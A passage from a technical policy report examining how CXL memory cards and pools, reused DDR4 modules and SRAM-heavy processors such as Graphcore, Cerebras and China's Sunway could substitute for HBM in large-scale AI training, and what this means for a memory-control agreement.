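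Copying data to a single GPU was as fast from the card as from DDR, because the GPU's own PCIe link was the limit in both cases. When both GPUs copied from one card at the same time, their combined speed was only about 25 GiB/s, less than half of what one GPU reached alone. Liaw and Chen attribute this to the single link the GPUs shared, but sharing a link should halve each GPU's speed and leave the total unchanged. Something else, perhaps in the card's controller or the CPU, must also have slowed the transfers.

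The simplest way to use the extra memory is to have the operating system place data alternately in DDR and CXL memory, regardless of what the data is. In the runs with one GPU and one card, this reduced throughput to between 72% and 94% of the baseline. The optimizer update slowed the most, which is consistent with the formula for optimizer offload. With 16 sequences of 4,096 tokens and an H100 that sustains 400 TFLOPS, the update should take about a seventh as long as the GPU's passes when the data is in DDR, and over half as long when the data is in memory a quarter as fast.

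Liaw and Chen's remedy is to place data according to how it is used. The 32-bit weights, gradients and Adam averages, which the CPU works on, go in local DDR. Activation checkpoints and the 16-bit copies of weights and gradients, which only travel to and from the GPUs, go on CXL. With two cards, the software also splits each GPU's data across both so that the GPUs don't compete for a single link.

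| Setup | Model size | Simple alternation | Placement by type of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, one card | 7 billion | 76–94% | 97–99% |
| One GPU, one card | 12 billion | 72–93% | 88–96% |
| Two GPUs, one card | both | 84–94% | 86–99% |
| One GPU, two cards | 12 billion | 89–98% | 100–101% |
| Two GPUs, two cards | both | 91–98% | at least 99% |

The percentages are relative to the baseline, which used only local DDR5. The larger model probably did worse with one card because its optimizer data didn't fit in local memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that data takes about 120 GB for the smaller model and 190 GB for the larger, but only 128 GB of DDR was available. With two cards, the overflow did no measurable harm. The CPU can read from DDR and both cards at once, which makes up for the lower speed of each card.

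These results are for small models on two GPUs, and matching the baseline only means matching ordinary DDR offload. CXL memory should be easier to use for pre-training because the batches are large. In the earlier example of eight H200s with a batch of 4 million tokens, the optimizer update from DDR takes less than 1% as long as the GPU passes. If the update ran four times slower from CXL, it would still take only about 3% as long as the passes, even without careful placement.

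Striping could be harder in a server with eight GPUs, because it works best with about as many cards as GPUs. According to *IBEX* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026), high-end servers typically have eight to ten PCIe slots, and GPUs and other accelerators take up many of them. Card size also limits how many DRAM chips fit on each card. Still, two 512 GB cards like the one in Liaw and Chen's first setup would add a terabyte, enough for the model states of another 64 billion parameters. A server with 1 TB of DDR and two of these cards could hold the 100-billion-parameter model.

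### Capacity without much bandwidth at Meta

Meta has used CXL memory on a much larger scale, though mostly for services such as caches, websites and data processing. Zhao, Gholkar and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria*, report what it adds to three generations of the company's servers:

| Server generation | CXL bandwidth | DDR bandwidth | CXL capacity relative to DDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 25% |
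| Second | 60 GB/s | 620 GB/s | 33% |
| Third | 60 GB/s | 620 GB/s | 37.5% |

The share of capacity on CXL has grown, while its bandwidth has stayed at about a tenth of DDR's. Zhao and colleagues spread the data of an application that needed more bandwidth over both kinds of memory. The best gain was 2.5%, with three parts of the data in DDR for every part on CXL. At two to one, the application ran 3% slower than with DDR alone. They also found that adding DDR bandwidth takes less power than adding PCIe lanes for CXL, so Meta uses the cards only for capacity.

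This works because most of these services leave much of their memory untouched for long periods. In Meta's cache service, half the memory had been idle for at least 19 minutes. The operating system moves idle data to CXL and brings it back to DDR if a program starts using it often. Three large applications with 100 to 150 GB each on CXL read and wrote that memory at only 1 to 3 GB/s.

Gholkar and colleagues also varied how much of the memory programs used frequently. Three quarters of the server's memory was DDR and one quarter was CXL. Average latency barely changed until about 75% of the data was in frequent use, beyond which the frequently used data no longer fit in DDR. With all of the data in frequent use, latency was 22% higher and total memory traffic fell from 139 to 106 GB/s.

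Training is closer to the second case, because every step uses all the model states. An operating system that ranks data by how recently a program used it could barely distinguish one part from another. But training software uses the layers in a known order, so it can decide for itself where to put each kind of data, as Liaw and Chen's software does. Meta's experience is good evidence that the hardware is reliable in everyday use, but weaker evidence about training speed.

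### Putting old modules in new servers

A DDR4 module doesn't work in a DDR5 slot, because the memory controller in a new CPU supports only DDR5. A CXL card has its own memory controller, so the CPU doesn't need to support the type of DRAM on the card. Meta uses such cards to put DDR4 from retired servers into new ones.

When Meta began the project, the CXL products on sale either came with their own DRAM or didn't support DDR4, so it designed a controller chip, Vistara, which runs four used 32 GB modules. Two of these chips add 256 GB of DDR4 to a server with 768 GB of DDR5. Gholkar and colleagues put the added memory's cost per gigabyte at 13% of local DDR5's, and its power per gigabyte at 70%.

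They give DRAM a useful life of 7 to 10 years and servers 3 to 5. In a later presentation, *Scaling CXL to Millions of Servers*, Gholkar and Al Maruf (2026) give 10 to 14 years for DRAM and 5 to 7 for servers. By either estimate, a module could serve in two servers in succession.

To reuse its retired memory modules, Meta must test them, have them ready when a factory assembles new servers, and keep spares for repairs. The controller also has to support many types of module. A small developer without its own retired servers would have more trouble, but suppliers now sell the hardware. Shilov (2026), in *Meta fights soaring hardware costs by reusing old DDR4 server memory*, mentions a similar controller from Panmnesia. TechPowerUp's *Penguin Solutions Introduces CXL-Enabled DDR4 Module to Help Address Memory Shortages* reports that Penguin Solutions introduced a card with eight DDR4 slots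 for AI systems in November 2026. It appears to be a DDR4 version of one of the cards that Liaw and Chen tested.

Old DDR4 would be slow for optimizer data, but perhaps fast enough when training steps are long. The 256 GB of DDR4 in one of Meta's servers could hold the model states of 16 billion parameters. An update moves 28 bytes per parameter, or 448 GB. At the 42 GB/s that Gholkar and colleagues measured for an equal mix of reads and writes, this takes about 11 seconds, compared with 1 second from the server's DDR5. Eleven seconds is a lot for a step that takes 10 seconds, but not for one that takes several minutes.

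### Why a count of new memory would miss much of the supply

An agreement could try to track memory by counting factory output. This suits HBM, which is hard to remove from the processor's package and reuse with a newer chip, so its useful life ends when the accelerator's does. But DDR modules can outlast the server they came in, so modules made in the past remain available.

Every 100,000 servers fitted like Meta's would hold 25.6 petabytes of reused DRAM that would not appear in a count of new production. That equals the HBM capacity of about 180,000 H200s, but with less than 1% of their bandwidth.

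Reuse adds less to the total supply when production has grown quickly. If factories made the same amount every year, keeping modules for ten years instead of five would double the stock in use. If output grew by 20% a year, doing so would increase the stock by only about 40%, because output was lower when the older modules were made.

Developers can also use old memory modules for training without CXL, by keeping the old servers. The A100 machine that MegaTrain ran on had DDR4. CXL lets developers combine old memory with a new CPU and new GPUs instead.

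A limit on new DDR would therefore take years to have its full effect. Even if all production stopped, many of the last modules made would still work seven to ten years later. To restrict DDR sooner, an agreement would also have to cover existing modules, including those in retired servers and on the second-hand market.

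## CXL memory pools shared between servers

A CXL card in a PCIe slot adds memory to one server only, so other servers can't use that memory even when it is idle. A CXL switch lets several servers draw on the same set of memory cards. The servers and a box holding the cards connect to the switch by cable, and the switch passes each server's reads and writes to the right card.

The servers can use such a box in two ways. With pooling, each server gets part of the memory to itself, and software can change the division later. With sharing, several servers address the same region, so one can read what another has written. Offloaded optimizer states need only pooling, because ZeRO already gives each server its own slice to update. Weights could benefit from sharing, since every server needs all of them.

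### What each version of CXL allows

CXL versions differ mainly in how many servers can share the same memory and whether the hardware keeps the data consistent across them. *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps up to CXL 3.0, and Introl's *CXL 4.0 Infrastructure Planning Guide* covers the latest version.

| CXL version | What it offers several servers | Underlying link | Hardware at the end of 2026 |
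|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | nothing, since each card belongs to one server | PCIe 5.0 | on sale |
| 2.0 | a switch and a pool that servers can divide | PCIe 5.0 | switch in production |
| 3.0 to 3.2 | several levels of switches, and shared memory that hardware keeps consistent | PCIe 6.0 | mostly samples and pilot production |
| 4.0 | faster links that reach further | PCIe 7.0 | none on sale |

The chip company XConn made the first commercial CXL 2.0 switch, which has 256 lanes, enough for sixteen full-width ports. Marvell has since bought XConn and lists a CXL 2.0 switch as in production (Marvell, 2026). Marvell expected to send customers the first samples of a CXL 3.0 switch in the third quarter of 2026.

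Other CXL 3 hardware is at a similar stage. In *Modeling the Potential of Message-Free Communication via CXL.mem*, Vanecek, Turner and colleagues (2026) found no CXL 3.0 memory products on the market and had to imitate one with Intel's discontinued Optane memory. *Panmnesia boosts CXL scale with fabric switching* (Mellor, 2026) reports that Panmnesia has since begun sampling a switch. *Montage brings CXL 3.2 memory expansion to AI data centres* (Li, 2026) reports that Montage has started pilot production of a CXL 3.2 memory controller.

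Small groups of servers may not need a switch. Marvell has announced controllers that up to four servers can share, with samples due in early 2027, according to *Marvell Structera X* (2026). One version takes up to 9 TB of DDR4, so developers could also pool old memory. However, reaching 9 TB would require much larger modules than the reused 32 GB modules in Meta's servers.

### Stale copies

Sharing memory, unlike pooling it, can leave servers working with out-of-date data. If one server changes a value in the pool, the new value may stay in its CPU's cache while another server keeps using an old copy. CXL 2.0 does not prevent this, so software has to write new data back to the pool and discard old copies before reading.

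The time it takes to write to a shared pool depends heavily on the method. *Beluga* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CPU took 282 microseconds to write 16 KB when the pool was marked as uncacheable, because the CPU waited for every store to finish. With instructions that bypass the cache, the same write took 2.4 microseconds. For transfers from a GPU, however, uncached memory worked best.

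CXL 3.0 specifies a hardware solution, but it may never cover a whole pool. The hardware must track which server has a copy of what, and the overhead grows with the number of servers and the amount of memory. *Aquifer* (2026) cites a finding that full coverage is economically unrealistic, and Ganesan (2026) expects the hardware to cover only a small region. *Shared CXL memory pools come with steep software tax* (Downing, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington tested a pool shared by four servers and found that the software greatly reduced performance.

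Shared pools therefore suit data that servers write once and then only read. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) uses one to hold the weights of finished models. Training is harder to support because it changes the weights at every step, although these updates happen at known points in the program.

### CXL-CCL: the pool as a network

In *CXL-CCL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a shared pool during training to pass data between GPUs in different servers. This is normally the job of a network such as InfiniBand, which is common in AI clusters. The team included researchers from XConn and from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

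The test system had three servers, each with one H100 and 256 GB of DRAM, connected through an XConn switch to a 768 GB pool made up of six 128 GB Micron memory cards. A CPU's reads from the pool took 658 nanoseconds, compared with 214 from its own DDR. The extra 444 nanoseconds matter little for large transfers, because copying 1 GB at 20 GB/s takes 50 milliseconds, over 100,000 times as long.

Bandwidth is the more serious limit. The next table combines measurements from CXL-CCL and Beluga, which both use XConn switches.

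| Path | Bandwidth in one direction |
|---|---|
| GPU over its own PCIe 5.0 link | 55 GB/s |
| GPU to or from the pool (CXL-CCL) | about 20 GB/s |
| GPU to or from the pool (Beluga) | 26 GB/s |
| CPU reading the pool through one adapter (Beluga) | 46 GB/s |
| CPU writing to the pool through one adapter (Beluga) | 33 GB/s |
| One memory device in the pool (Beluga) | 22.5 GB/s |

Xu and colleagues give two reasons why their GPUs stopped at 20 GB/s. Each CXL card has a half-width link, which carries at most 32 GB/s. Each GPU also has only one engine for copying data in each direction, so it couldn't go faster by using several cards at once.

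Yang and colleagues found a different bottleneck, in the part of the CPU that connects its PCIe devices to each other. They sent data through it between a GPU and a network card, without using CXL memory, and got only 23 to 33 GB/s. Two such pairs together reached 46 GB/s, so the limit seems to apply to each connection separately. This test is good evidence for their explanation, at least on their servers. But Liaw and Chen's GPU copied data from a CXL card in its own server as fast as from DDR, so the limit probably isn't inherent in CXL.

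Servers also slow each other down when they use the same card at once. With two servers, each got about half of the card's bandwidth. Ordinary DDR avoids this contention by spreading neighbouring data over all its channels, but the pool in CXL-CCL filled one card's addresses before starting on the next.

CXL-CCL spreads the data in software. When every server sends data to every other, each writes only to its own two cards. To send data, a GPU copies it into the pool, and the CPU then sets a flag, called a doorbell, to show that the data is ready. The receiving server clears its cached copy of the doorbell before each check to avoid reading an old value, then copies the data to its own GPU. Messages travel in several chunks, so the receiver can start on the first while the sender is still writing the rest.

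Xu and colleagues compared the pool with 200 Gbps InfiniBand, which carries 25 GB/s. Sharded training, which splits the model states between GPUs, relies mainly on two operations. The all-gather of the weights was on average 1.34 times as fast as over InfiniBand. The reduce-scatter, which adds up gradients and gives each GPU the total for its slice, was 1.43 times as fast, although with the smallest messages it ran at about half of InfiniBand's speed. The pool has no more raw bandwidth than this network, so its advantage probably comes from avoiding some of the copying and coordination that network transfers require.

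### The Llama-3-8B test

The team then trained Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. They used PyTorch's version of sharded training, which works much like ZeRO-3. Training was 1.11 times as fast with the pool as with InfiniBand.

The pool held only data in transit between GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states take up 128 GB, or 43 GB on each of the three H100s, so they fitted in HBM. The test therefore shows that a CXL pool can serve as the network in a small cluster, but gives little evidence about whether it can hold offloaded optimizer states.

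Even as a network, the pool was compared with a fairly slow alternative. Nvidia's DGX H100 server has 400 Gbps (50 GB/s) of network bandwidth per GPU, twice as much as in this test and well above the 20 GB/s that a GPU got from the pool.

Xu and colleagues also report that CXL interconnect hardware costs 2.75 times less than InfiniBand, but this compares only the switches, at $5,800 for CXL and $16,000 for InfiniBand. Yang and colleagues list the same prices and note that the $5,800 is for a sample. They also give $210 for a CXL adapter and $1,745 for a network card, which would widen the gap. But the CXL pool needs a box of DRAM that InfiniBand doesn't. At February 2026 contract prices, 768 GB of DDR5 costs $10,000 to $11,500, about the same as the $10,200 saved on the switch.

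### From three servers to a rack

Adding servers to the same pool makes them compete for the same cards. The team had only three servers, so it emulated six and twelve. With twelve servers sharing the same six cards, a broadcast from one server to all the others took about 2.5 times as long as with three.

An all-reduce, which gives every GPU the full sum of all the gradients, took 8.7 to 12.2 times as long. In CXL-CCL's version, each of $n$ servers reads the complete gradients of all the others. If the gradients take up $G$ bytes, the amounts that each server must receive are

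$$\text{pool: } (n-1)\,G \qquad\qquad \text{ring network: } \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,G$$

In a ring network, each server adds its own gradients to a partial sum and passes it on, so no server needs all the original gradients. With three servers, the pool requires $2G$ and the ring $1.3G$. With twelve, the pool requires $11G$ and the ring $1.8G$.

Sharded training mostly avoids the all-reduce, but it still needs enough cards to supply the GPUs. Six cards, at about 20 GB/s each, can supply about six GPUs, fewer than a single large server contains. An XConn switch has room for sixteen half-width cards if half its lanes go to them. Xu and colleagues expect only a small number of servers to share a pool. A developer who couldn't buy InfiniBand might therefore use CXL within a rack, but would need another network to connect thousands of GPUs.

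Adding up the gradients inside the memory controller would reduce the traffic, because each server would then read only the result. *NEURON-Fabric* (Wang, Huang and Lung, 2026) simulates a simplified version, in which the controller counts only whether each gradient is positive or negative. The accuracy of one small image model fell from 74.5% to about 73% when the last layer's gradients stayed in full precision, and fell further when they did not. Nobody has yet shown that this method works for large language models.

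### Beluga: 8 TB for inference

Beluga, a working memory pool that Yang and colleagues built at Alibaba Cloud, has 8 TB of DDR5 behind two XConn switch chips. Up to sixteen servers can connect to it and share a total bandwidth of 1 TB/s.

Alibaba uses the pool for inference, which means running a trained model. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token. It reuses them for each new word of its answer, and can reuse them for other requests that start with the same text. With Beluga, any server can fetch these results from the pool, even if another server computed them. This cut the wait for the first word of an answer by 89.6% compared with a pool that servers reach over a network.

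Most other work on CXL pools also focuses on inference. The CXL Consortium's *Overcoming the AI Memory Wall* describes a similar demonstration with XConn's hardware and says that pools can grow to 100 TiB per cluster. At 16 bytes per parameter, a pool of that size would hold the model states of nearly 7 trillion parameters.

DRAM accounts for almost all of the cost of a large pool. Jang and colleagues, most of whom work for the memory maker SK hynix, put the price of about 15 TB of DRAM in 256 GB modules at $815,000. At that rate, Beluga's 8 TB would cost around $435,000, many times the price of its switches.

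Their own design replaces most of the DRAM with flash, which cuts the estimated cost of 15 TB to about $40,000. It works well for the KV cache because servers mostly read old results and write only new ones. It would work less well for optimizer states because every training step rewrites them all.

### Optimizer states in a shared pool

Nobody appears to have published a measured training run that keeps optimizer states in a pool shared between servers. *Efficient Tensor Offloading Based on CXL Memory Pool*, by Ma, Xu and colleagues, comes closest, but its "pool" is four CXL cards with 1 TB of DDR5 in a single server with eight V100s. For a 50-billion-parameter model, the cards held the optimizer states and the server's own DDR held the 16-bit weights. Across the paper's tests, throughput was up to 72.7% higher than with ZeRO-Infinity and flash. The paper's figures for several servers are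 extrapolations.

Beluga's specifications allow a rough estimate of what a shared pool could do. Suppose sixteen servers, each with eight H200s that sustain 400 TFLOPS apiece, divide its 8 TB equally. The pool can hold the model states of 500 billion parameters. The optimizer update moves 28 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB, which takes 14 seconds at 1 TB/s. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the GPU passes take about 234 seconds, so the update would lengthen the step by about 6%. If the servers kept the same data in their own DDR, at 500 GB/s per server, the update would take less than 2 seconds.

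This assumes that the servers can use the pool's full bandwidth without interfering with each other, so real results would probably be worse. Still, the figures don't rule out keeping optimizer states in a pool for large-batch training. This may be untested simply because the hardware is so new and there is much more demand for memory in inference.

Streaming the weights from the pool is harder. The servers could share a single copy of the weights in the pool, which every GPU would read directly, replacing the all-gather. But the example has 128 GPUs, so each would get only about 8 GB/s of the pool's bandwidth and would need around 51,000 tokens per step to hide the transfers. If each server read the weights once and its GPUs exchanged slices over their fast links, about 6,400 tokens per GPU would be enough. The batch of 4 million tokens provides 31,000 per GPU, so only the second method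 would work at full speed.

### What pooling adds to offload

Pooling mostly helps with capacity. A server that normally has 2 to 4 TB of DDR could borrow all 8 TB of a pool like Beluga's when the other servers aren't using it. But a server with eight H200s would take about 30 years to train a 500-billion-parameter model that fits in this memory on a trillion tokens.

Pooling also makes better use of idle memory when servers need it at different times, which is common in cloud computing, where customers run different programs. In a large training run, each server holds about the same amount of data from start to finish, so there is little idle memory to lend. Under a memory control, pooling therefore probably wouldn't greatly increase how much large-scale training a given stock of DDR can support, though a developer who runs many small jobs would gain more.

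A shared CXL pool doesn't give GPUs more bandwidth. In both CXL-CCL and Beluga, a GPU got less than half of its PCIe link's bandwidth from the pool, and that link is already far slower than HBM. Yang and colleagues propose connecting GPUs directly to the switch, which would avoid the CPU bottleneck, but most PCIe GPUs don't support CXL.

Future CXL 4.0 hardware could narrow the bandwidth gap between DDR and HBM. According to Introl, a connection that combines several ports could carry 1.5 TB/s, about 30% of the H200's HBM bandwidth. Only accelerators designed to connect to it would benefit, and the pool would need enough DRAM channels to supply that bandwidth.

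## Processors with no memory faster than DDR outside the chip

In the systems described so far, the accelerator works on data held in HBM, GDDR or similarly fast memory, and DDR is only a second tier. If an agreement covered GDDR as well as HBM, a developer might have to use processors with nothing but DDR outside the chip. Twelve channels of DDR5 supply about 500 GB/s, roughly a tenth of the bandwidth of an H200's HBM. A processor can make up for this by using each number many times before discarding it, but that takes a lot of SRAM on the chip.

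### How SRAM substitutes for bandwidth

Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix $A$ by a $k \times n$ matrix $B$ takes $mnk$ multiplications and about as many additions. A chip that could hold both matrices and the result, $C$, would read each number only once. Large matrices don't fit, so the chip has to read the same numbers several times.

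*A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (Smith, Lowery and colleagues, 2017) proves that any program multiplying large matrices in the ordinary way must move at least about $2mnk/\sqrt{S}$ numbers between the chip and outside memory, where $S$ is how many numbers the chip can hold. Hong and Kung had shown in 1981 that this minimum falls with the square root of $S$. Smith and colleagues settled the constant at 2, because a known type of method reaches their limit.

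In that method, the chip keeps a square block of $C$ in SRAM, with sides of $\sqrt{S}$ numbers:

1. It reads $\sqrt{S}$ numbers from a column of $A$ and $\sqrt{S}$ numbers from a row of $B$.
2. It multiplies every number in the first group by every number in the second and adds the $S$ products to the block.
3. It repeats this for all $k$ columns of $A$, then writes out the finished block and starts on another.

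Each round does $S$ multiplications and $S$ additions but reads only $2\sqrt{S}$ numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the arithmetic intensity is

$$\frac{2S}{2 \times 2\sqrt{S}} = \frac{\sqrt{S}}{2} \text{ FLOP per byte}$$

For example, 50 MB of SRAM, about as much as the H200 has in its main cache, holds 25 million 16-bit numbers. The square root of 25 million is 5,000, and the chip can do half that many operations, or 2,500, for each byte it reads from DDR. DDR at 500 GB/s could in principle support 1,250 TFLOPS, which is more than the H200's peak speed.

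SRAM is an expensive substitute for bandwidth because the bandwidth a chip needs is inversely proportional to the square root of its SRAM capacity. A chip with half the bandwidth needs four times as much SRAM to run at the same speed, and one with a tenth of the bandwidth needs a hundred times as much.

### Why real training falls short

The 1.25 PFLOPS figure assumes ideal conditions. The next table makes three of the assumptions more realistic, one at a time.

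| Assumption, added in turn | FLOP per byte | Speed at 500 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal blocks in 50 MB of SRAM | 2,500 | 1,250 TFLOPS |
| The chip keeps partial sums in 32 bits | 1,770 | 880 TFLOPS |
| It also writes out the results, with $k$ = 8,192 | 1,450 | 730 TFLOPS |
| Blocks are sixteen times as long as they are wide | 750 | 380 TFLOPS |

Training normally adds up products in 32 bits to avoid rounding errors, so the same SRAM holds a block with half as many numbers as it would at 16 bits. Writing out the results is negligible if $k$ is very large, but in a real model $k$ is often only the width of a layer.

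The sixteen-to-one shape is only an illustration, but real software uses long, thin blocks too. Smith and colleagues found that the standard method for CPUs is close to their limit for one level of cache but far from it for the largest, where it keeps a short, very wide strip of a matrix. This does little harm on a CPU with enough memory bandwidth. If bandwidth becomes scarce, they suggest keeping a square block in the largest cache instead. *The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2019) extends the method to several levels of cache. Better software could recover some of this loss.

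Other parts of training get little benefit from blocking. Normalisation, which rescales each token's activations, does perhaps ten operations on every number. If the chip reads and writes each 2-byte number once, it does 2.5 operations per byte, or 1.25 TFLOPS at 500 GB/s. In attention, the step in which tokens draw on earlier tokens, $k$ is often only 128. Computing one attention score then takes 256 operations, and if the chip writes every 2-byte score to DDR, it can't exceed 64 TFLOPS at the same bandwidth.

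Fusing operations avoids much of this traffic, but normalisation usually needs a token's entire row of results. With a width of 10,240, that row is nearly three times as long as the side of the square block in the example, so the chip must use a less efficient block shape or have more SRAM.

The optimizer's traffic now shares the DDR with everything else, but it remains negligible with large batches.

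### Graphcore: 900 MB of SRAM and slow DDR4

Graphcore, a British company, built its processors around SRAM. Its GC200 chip, launched in 2020, has 1,472 cores with 624 KB of SRAM each. *Evaluating Emerging AI/ML Accelerators* (Peng, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives the total as 900 MB and the bandwidth as 47.5 TB/s. That is about ten times the bandwidth of the H200's HBM.

Graphcore calls the memory outside the chip "streaming memory". Lacey (2020), in *Intelligent Memory for Intelligent Computing*, confirms that it consists of DDR4 modules. Graphcore's *Product description* lists only two modules, totalling up to 256 GB, for a machine with four GC200s. Two such modules have a combined theoretical bandwidth of 38 GB/s, and Peng and colleagues list 20 GB/s.

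The product description also lists 180 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which must refer to the SRAM. Graphcore's *Product description* for the later Bow-2000, which also uses two DDR4 modules, lists 261 TB/s. That is exactly four times the SRAM bandwidth that *Space Efficient Sequence Alignment for SRAM-Based Computing* (2023) gives for one Bow chip. That paper calls the memory outside the chip too slow for most computations.

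The matrix multiplication bound supports that view. Even if the four chips combined their 3.6 GB of SRAM perfectly, they could do at most about 21,000 operations per byte. At 20 GB/s, that is 420 TFLOPS, less than half the machine's peak of 1 PFLOPS.

According to Graphcore's *IPU hardware overview*, the cores can't read or write DDR directly. The program has to copy data in and out, and all the cores must synchronise before each copy. Lacey describes how software trains a model that doesn't fit in SRAM by dividing it into phases. For each phase, the software loads the weights and saved activations, computes, and stores whatever it needs later. One chip can compute while another loads data, and then they swap roles. Each chip can also load a slice of the weights and exchange slices with the others, as in ZeRO-Infinity.

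Smaller models rely less on DDR. To train BERT-Large, a language model with about 340 million parameters, Graphcore (2021) kept only the optimizer states in DDR and loaded them once per step.

The largest model that Graphcore's published code supports has 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. *GPT-3 training on IPUs using PopXL* states that training it takes at least 256 chips. Their combined 230 GB of SRAM cannot hold the model's 350 GB of 16-bit weights, so the software runs the model in phases. It takes many small batches through one phase before loading the next, much as GreedySnake does on GPUs. Graphcore acknowledges that performance is lower than for models that fit in SRAM, but reports no speed or results from a completed run.

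Peng and colleagues measured 16-bit matrix multiplication at many sizes. The GC200 averaged 56% of the throughput of Nvidia's A100 and was 25% faster than the V100. The matrices had to fit on the chip, which limited them to 10,496 on a side. The results are good evidence that a processor can compute quickly from SRAM, but they don't show how quickly it could compute from DDR.

They also tested SambaNova's SN10, which is closer to the design in question. It has 320 MB of SRAM and up to 1.5 TB of DRAM at 100 GB/s. *DABench-LLM* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the SN10's successor, the SN30, keeps all parameters and intermediate data in DDR and brings them onto the chip one section of the model at a time.

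By the bound, the SN10's SRAM and DRAM could support 630 TFLOPS, nearly twice its peak of 325. In the tests, it averaged only 28% of the A100's throughput, although the two chips have nearly the same peak speed. Memory was probably not the only reason, since Peng and colleagues attribute unstable results with larger matrices to how SambaNova's compiler assigned work to the chip. SambaNova added HBM to its next chip, the SN40L.

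Graphcore did not become a serious competitor to Nvidia. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost $205 million. In 2024 SoftBank agreed to buy it for around $500 million.

### Cerebras: a whole wafer of SRAM

Cerebras, an American company, makes one processor out of most of a silicon wafer, which chipmakers normally cut into dozens of processors. Its second version, the WSE-2, has an area of 46,225 mm², 56 times that of the GC200. Hu and colleagues list 850,000 cores for it and 40 GB of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 20 PB/s, over 4,000 times that of the H200's HBM. The CS-2 computer contains one WSE-2.

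A small model can stay on the wafer throughout training. At 16 bytes per parameter, the wafer's 40 GB can hold up to 2.5 billion parameters, or fewer once activations take their share. Larger models use weight streaming, in which an external store called MemoryX holds the model states. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the process. MemoryX sends one layer's weights to the wafer. The wafer computes with them and keeps the activations in SRAM. In the backward pass, the wafer returns each layer's gradients, and MemoryX updates the weights.

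This division of work resembles ZeRO-Infinity's, with SRAM in place of HBM. When a developer uses several wafers, each one receives the same weights and processes a different part of the batch.

MemoryX contains DRAM and flash. The benchmark doesn't specify the type of DRAM, but *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) refers to "weight servers", so the DRAM is probably ordinary DDR. The network limits how fast the weights arrive. Cerebras specifies 1.2 terabits per second (150 GB/s) for the CS-2, which a few DDR5 modules could supply.

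Whether 150 GB/s is enough depends on how many tokens the wafer can process at once, which is limited by its SRAM. In a white paper, Cerebras estimates that GPT-3 needs 7.5 TB for the activations of 3.2 million tokens. That is 2.3 MB per token, which matches storing one checkpoint at each of GPT-3's 96 layers. A wafer with 40 GB of SRAM could hold these checkpoints for at most 17,000 tokens.

In the forward pass, 17,000 tokens give 17,000 operations per byte of weights. At 150 GB/s, the wafer could run at about 2.5 PFLOPS, a third of its 7.5 PFLOPS peak. The backward pass does twice as much computation per byte, so the limited bandwidth would slow it less. Saving fewer checkpoints would leave room for more tokens but require more recomputation. By this estimate, a wafer could train even a GPT-3-sized model at a respectable speed with weights streamed from DDR, and SRAM capacity would limit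 training more than DDR speed.

Cerebras has used the system to train a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest Cerebras-GPT, to completion on a cluster of sixteen CS-2s. Cerebras also reports testing training with more than 175 billion parameters, which required changes only to the model's configuration. The finished 13-billion-parameter model is stronger evidence than a throughput test, but it is small by current standards.

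The current version, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM and can use up to 1.2 PB of external memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Much of the demand comes from running models. In January 2026, Cerebras and OpenAI announced a deal to use Cerebras hardware for inference, where very fast memory shortens the wait for each word of an answer.

### CPUs alone

Every server CPU already computes from DDR, so training on CPUs requires no new hardware. But ordinary CPUs are limited more by arithmetic speed than by memory bandwidth. The Grace CPU in the GH200 peaks at about 3 TFLOPS and has 500 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so it needs only 6 operations per byte read from memory to stay busy. At that peak speed, one Grace CPU would take over 800 years to train a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Some newer server CPUs have matrix multiplication units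 that make them much faster, but they are still far slower than a leading GPU.

China's latest Sunway supercomputer uses processors designed for heavy computation but has neither HBM nor GDDR. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* reports that each SW26010-Pro processor has 96 GB of DDR4 with a bandwidth of 307 GB/s. Each processor's 384 compute cores have 256 KB of SRAM apiece, about 100 MB in total.

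Splitting the SRAM between cores lowers the computing speed that the chip's DDR4 can support. If the chip could use all 100 MB as one block, the DDR4 could support over 1 PFLOPS. With only its own 256 KB, a core can do at most 181 operations per byte, or 56 TFLOPS for the whole chip. The chip's 16-bit peak is 55 TFLOPS, so the memory is just fast enough under ideal conditions, even if the cores don't share data.

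In 2022, a Chinese team presented BaGuaLu, a system that trained mixture-of-experts models on 96,000 of these processors, with over 37 million cores in total. It ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at slightly over 1 EFLOPS (a million TFLOPS). The team also showed that a model with 174 trillion parameters would fit in memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model's states would take 2.8 PB of the processors' 9.2 PB of DDR4.

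BaGuaLu is the strongest evidence that large-scale training can work with DDR alone. A machine that sustained 1 EFLOPS could do all the computation that went into GPT-3 in under four days. But BaGuaLu's results were also measurements of throughput, and the team didn't train the 14.5-trillion-parameter model to completion.

Each processor averaged about 10 TFLOPS, a fifth of its peak, so all 96,000 together matched roughly 2,500 H200s running at 400 TFLOPS each. DDR only partly explains the low share of peak, because mixture-of-experts models also need a lot of communication between processors.

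The Sunway machine is still used for science. *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores* (Tom's Hardware) reports that researchers used the machine to run an AI model of quantum chemistry. The newer *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), however, trains mixture-of-experts models on over 10,000 GPUs.

### What a country without HBM would have to build

A processor's peak speed divided by its outside bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do per byte to run at full speed.

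| Processor | On-chip SRAM | Outside memory | Bandwidth | Peak 16-bit speed | FLOP per byte for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 50 MB | HBM | 4,800 GB/s | 989 TFLOPS | 206 |
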